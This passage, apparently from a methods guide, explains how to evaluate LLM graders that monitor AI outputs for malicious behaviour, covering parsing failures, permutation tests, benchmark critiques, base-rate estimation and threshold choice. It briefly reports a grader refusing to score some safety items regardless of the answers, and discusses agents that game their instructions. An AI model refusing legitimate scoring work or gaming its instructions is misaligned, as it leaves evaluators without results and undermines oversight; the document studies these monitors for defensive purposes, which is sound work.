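*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested seven models that scored text from 1 to 10. Score extraction failed for fewer than 3% of each model's replies. More than half of the failures occurred because the model wrote the score in words or ran out of space before reaching it. Excluding so few replies did little harm in that study, but 3% of the stream would be 3,000 outputs, thirty times the number of malicious ones.

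Some errors produce a valid but wrong score. If the program reads only the first digit, a 10 becomes a 1, and the grader's most certain detections drop to the bottom of the ranking. In the running example, this would lower the AUROC only from 0.935 to 0.903, so a team that checked nothing else could easily miss it.

Researchers choose opposite defaults for grader replies they can't parse. *SafeStart* (2026) counts them as safe, which affected one of 213,816 replies from the guard model Llama Guard 3, where a stray "m" came before the word "unsafe". *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labels them "unknown" and scores them as safety failures. Either default is harmless when parsing failures are this rare. If 1% of replies in the stream couldn't be parsed, treating them as malicious would nearly double the number of flags at threshold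 7.

Refusals are harder to deal with because they may be concentrated among the malicious outputs. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, found that up to 70% of judgements involving unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked. If a grader failed on 70% of malicious outputs and caught 60% of the rest, its recall would be 0.18 with failures counted as benign and 0.88 with them counted as malicious. A refusal can therefore be useful evidence if the grader refuses far fewer benign outputs, so the team should measure the refusal rate for each class.

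A refusal may also depend on the task rather than the output. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) used Claude to score a Portuguese-language model and found that Claude refused to score two of the six safety items, regardless of the model's answers. This silently reduced the average to four items. The paper sensibly recommends reporting refusals for each item.

Sometimes the provider's own filter blocks the grader. In *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech models, OpenAI's moderation service blocked 300 of more than 62,000 judgements. The researchers read 50 of the blocked items, found them all safe and labelled all 300 safe. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of the blocked items, or 18, could still have been unsafe. Mislabelling 18 items would hardly affect a test with many unsafe answers, but it would matter in a stream where only one output in a thousand is malicious.

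A better practice is to record failures as a separate outcome. *JudgeSense* (2026) distinguishes verdicts, refusals and malformed replies, and never assigns a malformed reply the nearest label. *ArtifactBench* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated music, also keeps failures in the total number attempted, so that failing on hard cases can't improve a detector's results. The live system still needs a rule for outputs without a verdict, but the team can choose it once they know how many such outputs there are and which class they come from.

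### Looking at the scores

The next step is to count the distinct scores and plot their distribution for each class. The plots should show the percentage of each class that received each score, because 200 malicious outputs would be hard to see beside 10,000 benign ones on a plot of raw counts.

For the compressed grader, the malicious outputs are visibly further to the right than the benign ones. The constant grader has a single spike in the same place for both classes, and the random grader has two flat distributions. A tall spike at exactly 0, 0.5 or 1 among otherwise varied scores suggests a default value that the parsing check missed. Peaks at both ends for benign outputs may mean that someone recorded the grader's confidence in its verdict as its suspicion score.

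The next step is to calculate the AUROC, counting each tie as half a win. How ties are counted matters most for coarse scores. The running example would have an AUROC of 0.969 if ties counted as wins and 0.902 if they counted as losses. A grader that gives every output the same score would get 1 or 0 under those rules, instead of the correct 0.5.

### Comparing the AUROC with shuffled labels

A grader with no signal will rarely have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on a finite test set. A permutation test shows how far from 0.5 chance alone could take it:

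1. Keep every score where it is, and shuffle the labels among the outputs, so that a random 200 of the 10,200 count as malicious.
2. Calculate the AUROC with the shuffled labels.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count how many shuffled AUROCs are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one.

If $k$ of $B$ shuffles are that far away, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

A small p-value means that scores unrelated to the labels would rarely produce such a result. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001.

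For $m$ malicious and $n$ benign outputs without ties, a formula gives the standard deviation of the shuffled AUROCs:

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

| Malicious | Benign | Standard deviation with no signal | Range of about 95% of no-signal AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

Tied scores make the spread smaller. In the running example, which has many ties, it falls from 0.021 to about 0.017, so the grader's AUROC of 0.935 is about 26 standard deviations above 0.5. The permutation test accounts for ties automatically because it uses the real scores.

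The shuffling has to follow the structure of the test set. If each malicious output has a benign counterpart for the same task, the shuffle should swap labels at random within each pair. If the test set contains ten variants of each scenario, all with the same label, the shuffle should keep each scenario's labels together. Otherwise the test is too likely to give a false positive.

A low p-value doesn't show what the grader has detected. A grader that reacts only to a fixed phrase in the generated attacks, like the word-counting classifier that Abbasi and colleagues tried, would pass the permutation test easily and then fail on real attacks.

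#### A null result from ten malicious outputs

With 10 malicious and 1,000 benign outputs, a measured AUROC of 0.62 is within the range that chance would produce, but many results from graders with signal also fall in that range. A grader with a true AUROC of 0.70 would score in that range about two times in five.

The problem is worse for signal at the top of the ranking, which is the most valuable kind when malicious outputs are rare. A grader might place 20% of malicious outputs above almost every benign one and score the rest at random. Its true AUROC would be only about 0.60, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, and with ten malicious outputs it would look like a no-signal grader about three times in four. Yet if a threshold that caught that 20% had an FPR of 0.0005, the grader would catch 20 malicious outputs in the stream with 50 false alarms, as in the running example at threshold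 9.

Adding benign outputs barely helps. With 10 malicious outputs and a million benign ones, the standard deviation would still be 0.091. The team needs more malicious outputs, or it should report the result as inconclusive.

A grader with no signal can also appear to have some when the test set is small. If a team tries 20 prompts whose scores are unrelated to the labels and to each other, the best prompt will typically have an AUROC of about 0.67 on a test set with ten malicious outputs. The team should then retest that prompt on malicious outputs it did not use to choose the prompt.

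### A reversed scale

An AUROC far below 0.5 is evidence of signal. If the running example's scores were reversed, the AUROC would be 0.065, and subtracting each score from 11 would bring it back to 0.935. A reversal usually means that the prompt had the grader rate how safe the output was, or that the code stored the probability of "benign". The permutation test above counts shuffled AUROCs on both sides of 0.5, so it detects a reversal as readily as a correct ranking.

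It's best to find the cause in the prompt or code before reversing the scores. With ten malicious outputs, an AUROC of 0.38 could easily be chance, and if it is, the 0.62 that comes from reversing the scores is chance too.

### Testing the top of the ranking

A grader can have a high AUROC and still have no usable threshold. Suppose it ranks 1% of benign outputs above every malicious output and the other 99% below every malicious output. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but its first 999 flags in the stream would all be false alarms.

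Gulati and Wunder prove a result that explains why this can happen. Suppose a team reviews outputs from most to least suspicious and stops after a fixed share of them. AUROC depends on the share of errors found, averaged over every possible stopping point, so the result at 80% review counts as much as the result at 5%. In one of their experiments, AUROC showed no clear difference between a language model's verdict probabilities and a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. But at 5% review, the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

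*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a milder example. One of its monitors for language-model agents had an AUROC of 0.957 but a recall of only 0.64 at a threshold set to keep the FPR within 5%. The researchers had fixed a minimum recall of 0.80 in advance, so the monitor failed, although it clearly had signal.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) shows how quickly a score can lose its usefulness at low FPRs. One score's average recall was 28.4% at an FPR of 2%, 10.3% at 1% and 0.0% at 0.5%. Random flagging at an FPR of 0.5% would have a recall of 0.5%, so the score was no better than chance there. A guard model in the same comparison still had a recall of 33.7% at that FPR.

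The permutation test works for recall at a low FPR as well as for AUROC. The evaluator sets the FPR in advance, measures recall with the true labels, and compares it with recall after each shuffle. Testing recall this way can find signal that AUROC misses. For example, a grader may have an unremarkable AUROC but score two of ten malicious outputs above a threshold that only 1% of benign outputs reach. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about once in 230 tests.

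### Running obvious controls

Controls are outputs whose correct label is obvious. A positive control might be a script that sends a user's passwords to a stranger, with a comment saying that this is its purpose. A negative control might be a program that adds two numbers. Both should go through the same code as real outputs, including the step that shortens long inputs.

Five positive and five negative controls are enough for a rough test. If the scores were unrelated to the labels and had no ties, all five positives would outrank all five negatives only 1 time in 252. A grader that fails has a fault that more test data will not fix. For example, the code may be sending it the task without the output, or cutting off the malicious step at the end of a long agent run.

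An empty output is another useful control. If it gets the same score as everything else, the output text may never be reaching the grader.

Both kinds of control are necessary, because the constant grader passes any number of positive controls at a threshold of 0.5. Passing both kinds shows only that the grader can recognise blatant malice, which is little evidence that it can detect subtle attacks.

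### A verdict that never changes

If a yes/no grader answers "malicious" for all 10,200 outputs and passes the input checks, the next step is to get a finer score from token probabilities, a stated number or repeated runs. The probability of "malicious" might range from 0.80 to 0.99 across the outputs and rank them as well as the compressed grader does.

The team then repeats the tests on the new score. It can reasonably abandon the grader if the test set has a couple of hundred malicious outputs, the AUROC is within the no-signal range, and recall at a low FPR is no better than chance. If none of 200 malicious outputs scores above the chosen threshold, then by the rule of three, recall at that threshold is below about 1.5%. The grader might still detect other kinds of malice, but it's no use for the kinds in the test set.

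### PreAct-Bench and the F1 score of flagging everything

*PreAct-Bench* shows how hard this diagnosis becomes when a paper reports only one operating point. It contains 1,000 pairs of plans, one ethical and one leading to an unethical act, drawn from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Graders read only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict where the plan leads.

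The main results use F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}$$

On balanced data, a grader that flags everything has as many false positives as true positives and no misses, so its F1 is 2/3, or 0.667. The small model Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct scored exactly 0.667 in all five domains, and Gemma3-4B scored between 0.664 and 0.668.

On balanced data, a grader that flags everything has an F1 of about 0.667, but so does any other grader whose recall equals (1 + FPR)/2, including one that catches half of the unethical plans with no false alarms. F1 alone therefore can't show that a grader flagged everything. In the academic domain, Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 50.5% of the unethical plans with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.671. Gemma3-4B's F1 there was 0.668.

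The appendix confirms the suspicion for Gemma3-4B in four domains. The model missed at most 0.5% of the unethical plans, and its precision, adjusted to a base rate of 8%, was 0.080. Precision equal to the base rate means recall and FPR are equal, so the model also flagged nearly every ethical plan. For daily life, the appendix gives a miss rate of 62%. That would limit F1 to 0.55, which contradicts the 0.664 in the main results.

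For Qwen3-0.6B, the appendix gives miss rates of 73% to 78%, which can't produce an F1 above 0.43. The two sets of figures may come from different runs or versions of the model. The appendix figures suggest a grader that flags about a quarter of plans, while the other set suggests one that flags everything. But the adjusted precision in the appendix is between 0.068 and 0.083, close to the base rate, so neither set shows much sign of signal.

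Three guard models from the Qwen3Guard family are at the other extreme, with average F1 scores between 0.175 and 0.261. Two of them scored 0.039 on daily-life plans, which means that they caught only about 2% of the unethical plans if they raised no false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* also includes something close to a positive control, in which the graders were given the complete plans, including the openly unethical steps. Qwen3Guard-8B's detection score on daily-life plans then rose to 1.000, so the model was working. F1 can't show whether it flagged so few of the shortened plans because the task was difficult or because its threshold was too strict.

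#### What its "informative" test measures

*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70% at a base rate of 8%. For a grader with a recall of 75%, the precision condition requires an FPR of 2.8% or less. None of the seven models in its main comparison meets both conditions overall, although Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct meets them in academia and law.

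This is a reasonable minimum for a deployment with that base rate, but "informative" is a misleading name for it, because a grader can fail it and still provide useful information. Gemma3-27B fails with a precision of 35%. That precision and its miss rate of 13.9% imply an FPR of about 14%, so its J is about 0.72. Its flag multiplies the odds that a plan is unethical by about six. The running example's grader would also fail, despite its AUROC of 0.935. At threshold 7 it misses too many malicious outputs, and at threshold 5 its precision at an 8% base rate is only 62%.

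A test at one operating point also can't show whether a grader would pass at another threshold. *PreAct-Bench* required graders to give a suspicion score from 0 to 100, so each may have had many possible thresholds, but the paper reports neither the cut-off nor an AUROC. A stricter cut-off might have reduced Gemma3-27B's false alarms enough for it to pass. It might even have shown that Gemma3-4B's scores ranked outputs usefully.

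The verdict also depends on the base rate. At 0.1%, a grader with a recall of 0.75 would need an FPR of about 0.03% to reach 70% precision. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on *PreAct-Bench*, so its listed precision is 1.000. But the benchmark has only about 1,000 ethical plans, so the model's true FPR could be as high as 0.3%, which would lower its precision to 19% at a 0.1% base rate.

### Miss and false alarm rates on AutoMonitor-Bench

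Yang and colleagues report miss and false alarm rates separately, which makes the diagnosis easier. If a grader's flags are unrelated to the labels, its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to 1, and J is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. Across their 22 models, miss rates ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.7, and models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (correlation −0.54).

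For four of the models, they compared the verdict-only and evidence prompts with a few-shot prompt, which included some labelled examples. Each cell in this table gives the miss rate, the false alarm rate and J:

| Grader | Verdict only | With evidence | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 / 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.18 / 0.48 / 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17 / 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.13 / 0.53 / 0.34 | 0.22 / 0.35 / 0.43 |
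| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.15 / 0.36 / 0.49 | 0.07 / 0.58 / 0.35 | 0.11 / 0.46 / 0.43 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 / 0.39 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.36 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.29 / 0.41 |

With about 1,500 examples of each class, every J in the table is far too large to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting mainly shifts the operating point. That looks right for three of the models, because asking for evidence reduced misses but added false alarms. Qwen3-14B is an exception, since asking for evidence reduced both its error rates.

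Signal alone doesn't make any of these graders usable on rare misbehaviour. DeepSeek-V3 with the evidence prompt flagged 97% of the solutions that gamed their instructions, but also 74% of the benign solutions to the same tasks. At those rates, precision would be 0.13% in a stream where 0.1% of outputs are malicious. The graders gave only yes/no verdicts, so we can't tell whether a stricter threshold would do better.

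J can also understate signal that matters at a low base rate. Yang and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3-8B on different kinds of misbehaviour and tested them on programs that gamed their instructions, a kind that they treat as unseen in training:

| Training data | Recall | FPR | J | Recall / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.466 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.101 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 10 |
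| Sycophantic answers | 0.848 | 0.790 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| All training data | 0.221 | 0.007 | 0.21 | 32 |

The version trained on insecure code flags almost nothing, and the one trained on sycophantic answers flags almost everything. Both have a J close to zero, but a flag from the insecure-code version multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by about ten, while a flag from the sycophancy version hardly changes them.

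Training on all the data raised the miss rate from 43% to 78%, which Yang and colleagues treat as a failure to generalise, but it also cut the FPR from 47% to 0.7%. Randomly discarding the untrained model's flags until its recall matched the trained model's would leave an FPR of about 18%, so the training improved the grader for a low base rate. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the FPRs of 1.0% and 0.7% each rest on at most four false positives. The whole test set has only 438 benign examples for this kind of misbehaviour.

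### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many replies contain no score or verdict | Parsing failures, refusals or a provider's filter | Record failures separately, compare their rates by class and repair the parser |
| The grader flags everything or nothing, but its AUROC is clearly above 0.5 | Badly placed threshold | Choose a new threshold from measured recall and FPR |
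| Every output gets the same verdict or score | Coarse answer format, or the output never reaches the grader | Send an empty output and obvious controls, then obtain a finer score |
| AUROC is clearly below 0.5 | Reversed scale | Find the reversal in the prompt or code, then reverse the scores |
| AUROC is within the no-signal range, with few malicious outputs | Too little evidence, or no signal | Add malicious outputs before deciding |
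| AUROC is high, but recall at a low FPR is near zero | Benign outputs fill the top of the ranking | Read the highest-scoring benign outputs and revise the instructions |
| Obvious controls get the wrong scores | Missing or shortened input, or confusing instructions | Inspect the exact text that the grader receives |
| Controls pass, but a finer score shows no signal on a couple of hundred malicious outputs | The grader can't recognise this kind of malice | Use a stronger model or give the grader more information |

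## Estimating how common malicious outputs are

Recall and FPR come from a test set, but precision also depends on the base rate in real traffic. A threshold chosen by weighing misses against false alarms depends on the base rate too, because the number of misses is proportional to the number of malicious outputs.

The grader's flag rate (the share of all outputs it flags) is not an estimate of the base rate. In the running example's stream, 0.1% of outputs are malicious, but the grader flags about 10% of outputs at threshold 3, 1.059% at threshold 7 and 0.07% at threshold 9.

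### Correcting the flag rate

Flags come from malicious outputs at the rate TPR and from benign ones at the rate FPR, so

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + \pi\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

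The denominator is Youden's J. If TPR equals FPR, the flag rate is the same at every base rate, and the formula divides zero by zero. This happens with any grader that flags everything, like the three in the previous section.

At threshold 7 in the stream, the correction gives (0.01059 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01) = 0.001, which matches the true base rate of 0.1%. It matches only because the example uses the exact FPR. Based on the test set, the true FPR could be from about 0.8% to 1.2%. An FPR of 0.8% would give an estimated base rate of 0.4%, and 1.2% would give −0.2%.

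Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the estimate. For a flag rate $f$ among $n$ outputs, and a test set with $m$ malicious and $r$ benign outputs, it is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \pi^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{r}\right]$$

In the running example, the standard error is 0.18 percentage points, nearly twice the base rate. About 90% of the variance comes from the FPR term and only 0.1% from the recall term. A bigger benign test set would reduce the standard error, but even if the team knew the FPR exactly, random variation in the number of false alarms would leave it at about 0.055 percentage points.

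Edwards and colleagues run into the same problem in a real HIV survey. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 points, largely because the estimate of the test's false positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people.

The correction is useless if the team measured FPR on random traffic that it assumed was benign without reading it. That "FPR" is the flag rate, so the corrected base rate will be about zero whatever the true rate is.

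Dobi and colleagues apply the correction at Pinterest when the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the stream, the FPR is 94% of the flag rate, so the correction is needed, but the test set is far too small to make it precise.

If a grader flags nothing, a team that knows its recall on real cases can still put an upper bound on the base rate. With a recall of 0.2, no flags on 100,000 outputs would put the base rate below about 0.015%, by the rule of three. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge for customer-transaction agents that had a recall of about 0.2 and reported no defects in one deployment. The paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative about the true rate, which is correct only if the recall is unknown.

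### Having people check the flags

Reviewers can remove the uncertainty about FPR by reading the flagged outputs. At threshold 7, they would confirm 60 of the 1,059 flags. Dividing 60 by the recall of 0.60 gives 100 malicious outputs, or 0.1% of the stream.

Given the recall interval of 0.53 to 0.67, this estimate becomes a range of 90 to 113 malicious outputs. The range widens to roughly 80 to 120, or 0.08% to 0.12% of all outputs, after allowing for chance variation in which malicious outputs the grader caught. Labeling would take about 35 hours at two minutes per label.

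This method assumes that the grader catches the same share of malicious outputs in real use as in the test set. If its recall on real outputs is 0.30, the 60 confirmed cases imply 200 malicious outputs, not 100. Test sets often contain unusually obvious attacks, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction also relies on recall from the test set, so it doesn't fix this error.

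The reviewers also have to be accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 999 false alarms, the estimate would rise from 100 to about 117.

The 60 confirmed cases show that at least 0.06% of the stream is malicious, whatever the grader's recall. To estimate how many more malicious outputs there are, the team has to label some unflagged outputs, preferably by sampling within score bands.

### Combining the grader with a random sample

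Another family of methods uses human labels on a random sample of traffic to correct the grader's results on the rest. The best known is prediction-powered inference (PPI). It starts with the flag rate and adds the average difference between label and flag in the sample, counting malicious labels and flags as 1 and everything else as 0:

$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{PPI}} = \text{flag rate} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\text{label}_j - \text{flag}_j)$$

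Here $m$ is the number of labelled outputs. As long as the sample is random, the estimate is right on average, even if the grader is bad. PPI++, a refinement, gives the grader a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well its flags predict the labels.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect grader that beats chance, when both use the same random labelled sample. In their simulations, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ when the judge was right 60% of the time on each class. But they only simulated base rates between 10% and 90%.

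When 0.1% of outputs are malicious, their formulas show that PPI can be worse than ignoring the grader. If reviewers label 1,059 random outputs from the stream, the same number as before, the labels alone give a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, while PPI gives 0.31 points.

*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) explains that the variance of such an estimate depends on the differences between labels and predictions. In the stream, the flag is wrong for about 1% of outputs, while only 0.1% are malicious, so subtracting the flags adds more noise than it removes. PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader a weight of about 0.06, but it lowers the variance by only about 3%.

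| Method at threshold 7 | Labels needed from the stream | Standard error (percentage points) | Needs test-set rates to carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0 | 0.18 | Recall and FPR |
| Check every flag, divide by recall | 1,059 | 0.01 | Recall |
| Random sample alone | 1,059 | 0.10 | No |
| PPI | 1,059 | 0.31 | No |
| PPI++ | 1,059 | 0.10 | No |
| Check every flag and sample 4,000 unflagged outputs by score band | 5,059 | 0.025 | No |

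Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that PPI is biased if the labelled set has a different base rate from the traffic. An enriched test set always has a different base rate. In the running example, the 10,200 test outputs include 200 malicious ones and 220 flags. With these as the labelled sample, PPI would estimate the base rate as 1.059% − 20/10,200, or 0.86%, which is more than eight times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not have this bias, because it uses only the error rates within each class from the labelled set.

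Lee and colleagues also worked out when corrected grader results give a better estimate than the same number of random human labels. The grader does best when the two classes are equally common. At a base rate of 0.1%, a grader with a recall of 0.60 would need an FPR below about 0.012% to meet their condition. They tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, where the classes were much more balanced, and none met the condition for that task.

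Choosing which outputs to label helps more. Dobi and colleagues give posts with higher risk scores a greater chance of selection, then weight the results to compensate. With the same number of labels, this found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone. In their simulation with a base rate of 0.5%, moderately favouring high scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Favouring them much more aggressively made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the moderate version. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) similarly reports that a few extreme selection probabilities made targeted sampling worse than uniform sampling.

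*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) goes further by updating the model after each label and using it to choose the next item. This usually beat an older method that had to accept or skip items in a fixed order, although simpler methods sometimes did as well or better. In the experiments, the method favoured items the model was unsure about. When malicious outputs are rare, a team should make sure that outputs the model confidently rates as benign still have a reasonable chance of selection, because the worst misses are among them.

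### Comparing models

Sometimes a team only needs to know which of two models misbehaves more often. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that the best judge for this purpose is the one with the highest J, or equivalently the highest balanced accuracy. If the true base rates of two models differ by $\Delta x$, the expected difference in their flag rates is

$$\Delta y = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\Delta x = J\,\Delta x$$

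FPR adds the same amount to both flag rates, so it cancels out of the difference between them. A judge with a higher J therefore preserves more of the true difference.

In 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models, selecting a judge by balanced accuracy identified the one that best ranked the models 75.2% of the time. The rate was 70.7% for macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Balanced accuracy also performed best when only 0.5% to 5% of the examples used to evaluate the judges were positive.

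The derivation is correct, but it leaves out noise. False alarms cancel on average, but their random variation does not. With $n$ outputs from each model and a flag rate near $y$, the difference in standard errors is about

$$\frac{J\,\Delta x}{\sqrt{2y(1-y)/n}}$$

When malicious outputs are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms and $y$ is close to the FPR. The best judge is then roughly the one with the highest J/√FPR. Suppose one model has a base rate of 0.1% and another 0.2%, and the invented grader reads 100,000 outputs from each:

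| Threshold | J | Chance that the worse model gets more flags |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 79% |
| 7 | 0.59 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.40 | 96% |
| 9 | 0.20 | 94% |

Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold with the highest J. Here that is 3, the worst of the five. Their simulations could not reveal the problem because the models' base rates ranged from 1% to 50%. The judges' recall and FPR were also random numbers between 0 and 1, so only about one judge in a hundred had an FPR below 1%.

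One of their examples shows the problem even at a base rate of 20%. One judge has a recall of 0.25 and an FPR of 2.5%, and the other has a recall of 0.20 and no false alarms on 800 negatives. They prefer the first because its J is 0.225 instead of 0.20. But the first would need about a third more outputs than the second to detect a small difference between models with the same reliability. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would need nearly five times as many, even if the second judge's true FPR is as high as the rule of three allows.

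In their other example, J is higher for a judge with a recall of 0.76 and an FPR of about 15% than for one with a recall of 0.57 and an FPR of 8%. The two judges are about equally good at the example's base rate of 8.3%, and the second is slightly better at a base rate of 0.1%.

J is still a sensible choice when both classes are common, but when malicious outputs are rare, a team should compare judges using the formula that includes noise.

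Both versions assume that the grader has the same error rates on each model's outputs, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. At a low base rate, even a tiny difference in those rates is enough to ruin the comparison. If the grader's FPR at threshold 7 were 1.0% on one model and 1.1% on the other, the flag rates would differ by about 0.1 percentage points even if the models were equally malicious. Doubling the true base rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would change the flag rate by less, 0.059 points.

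Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a large violation of the shared-error-rate assumption when judges marked biology answers from two models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened this gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

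Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. When malicious outputs are rare, comparing the models' false positive rates directly is also useful, because a difference too small to notice in J can outweigh the real difference between the models.

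### Using a range of base rates

Often the evidence supports only a range. After reviewing the flags in the running example, a team could use 0.06% as the low end, which assumes the grader missed nothing. If the team thinks recall on real cases might be as low as 0.30, the high end is 0.2%.

A team with no labelled traffic needs a wider range, perhaps from 0.01% to 1%. It can then calculate precision across that range:

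| Threshold | Precision at π = 0.01% | Precision at π = 0.1% | Precision at π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 38% |
| 8 | 2.0% | 17% | 67% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 29% | 80% |

If a decision would be the same across the whole range, the team doesn't need a better estimate. For example, automatic blocking at threshold 7 would be a bad idea at all three base rates, because most of the blocked outputs would be benign. At threshold 9, whether blocking is a good idea depends on the base rate, so it would be worth labelling more traffic before deciding.

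A random sample with no malicious outputs can still lower the top of the range. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 random outputs puts the base rate below about 0.1%. Finding none does not justify setting the bottom of the range to zero.

The review workload depends much less on the base rate than precision does. At threshold 7, the grader would flag about 1,006 of 100,000 outputs at a base rate of 0.01%, 1,059 at 0.1% and 1,590 at 1%. A team can therefore plan how many reviewers it needs even if it knows the base rate only to within a factor of ten.

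## Choosing the threshold

A threshold fixes how many false alarms a team accepts for each extra malicious output it catches. In the running example's stream of 100,000 outputs, 100 of them malicious, the choices are:

| Threshold | Flags | Malicious outputs caught | False alarms | False alarms added per extra malicious output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 3.3 |
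| 8 | 240 | 40 | 200 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 1,059 | 60 | 999 | 40 |
| 5 | 4,071 | 75 | 3,996 | 200 |
| 3 | 10,075 | 85 | 9,990 | 599 |
| 2 | 30,065 | 95 | 29,970 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 | 99,900 | 13,986 |

The last column compares each threshold with the next one up. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 7 catches 20 more malicious outputs and adds 799 false alarms, or about 40 false alarms for each additional malicious output caught. Lowering it from 7 to 5 adds 200 false alarms for each one.

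### Putting a price on errors

If a team can say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, it can pick the threshold with the lowest expected cost per output:

$$\text{cost} = \pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\,C_{\text{false}}$$

$C_{\text{miss}}$ is the harm that a flag would have prevented, and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the loss from a false alarm. They affect the choice of threshold only through their ratio. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each false alarm, counting a miss as 100 false alarms means that preventing a miss is worth a little over three hours of reviewing.

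This table gives the total cost for the stream, counted in false alarms:

| Cost of a miss | Flag nothing | Threshold 8 | Threshold 7 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 3 | Flag everything | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,399 | 4,246 | 10,140 | 99,900 | 8 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6,200 | 4,999 | 6,496 | 11,490 | 99,900 | 7 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 30,200 | 20,999 | 16,496 | 17,490 | 99,900 | 5 |
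| 1,000 | 100,000 | 60,200 | 40,999 | 28,996 | 24,990 | 99,900 | 3 |

Threshold 2 becomes the best choice when one miss is as bad as about 2,000 false alarms. When a miss is worse than about 14,000 false alarms, the best choice is to flag everything, which means having people read all the traffic and switching the grader off.

The same rule has a simple form on the ROC curve. A small rise in FPR adds $(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{false}}\,d\text{FPR}$ to the cost, and the rise in recall that comes with it saves $\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}\,d\text{TPR}$. The cost is lowest where these are equal, so the best operating point is where the slope of the curve is

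$$\frac{d\,\text{TPR}}{d\,\text{FPR}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss in the stream is as bad as 100 false alarms, this slope is 999/100, or about 10. The invented grader's curve has a slope of 25 between thresholds 8 and 7 and 5 between thresholds 7 and 5, so the team should stop at 7. A curve that gets steeper again further along may have several such stopping points, so the team should then calculate the expected loss at every threshold.

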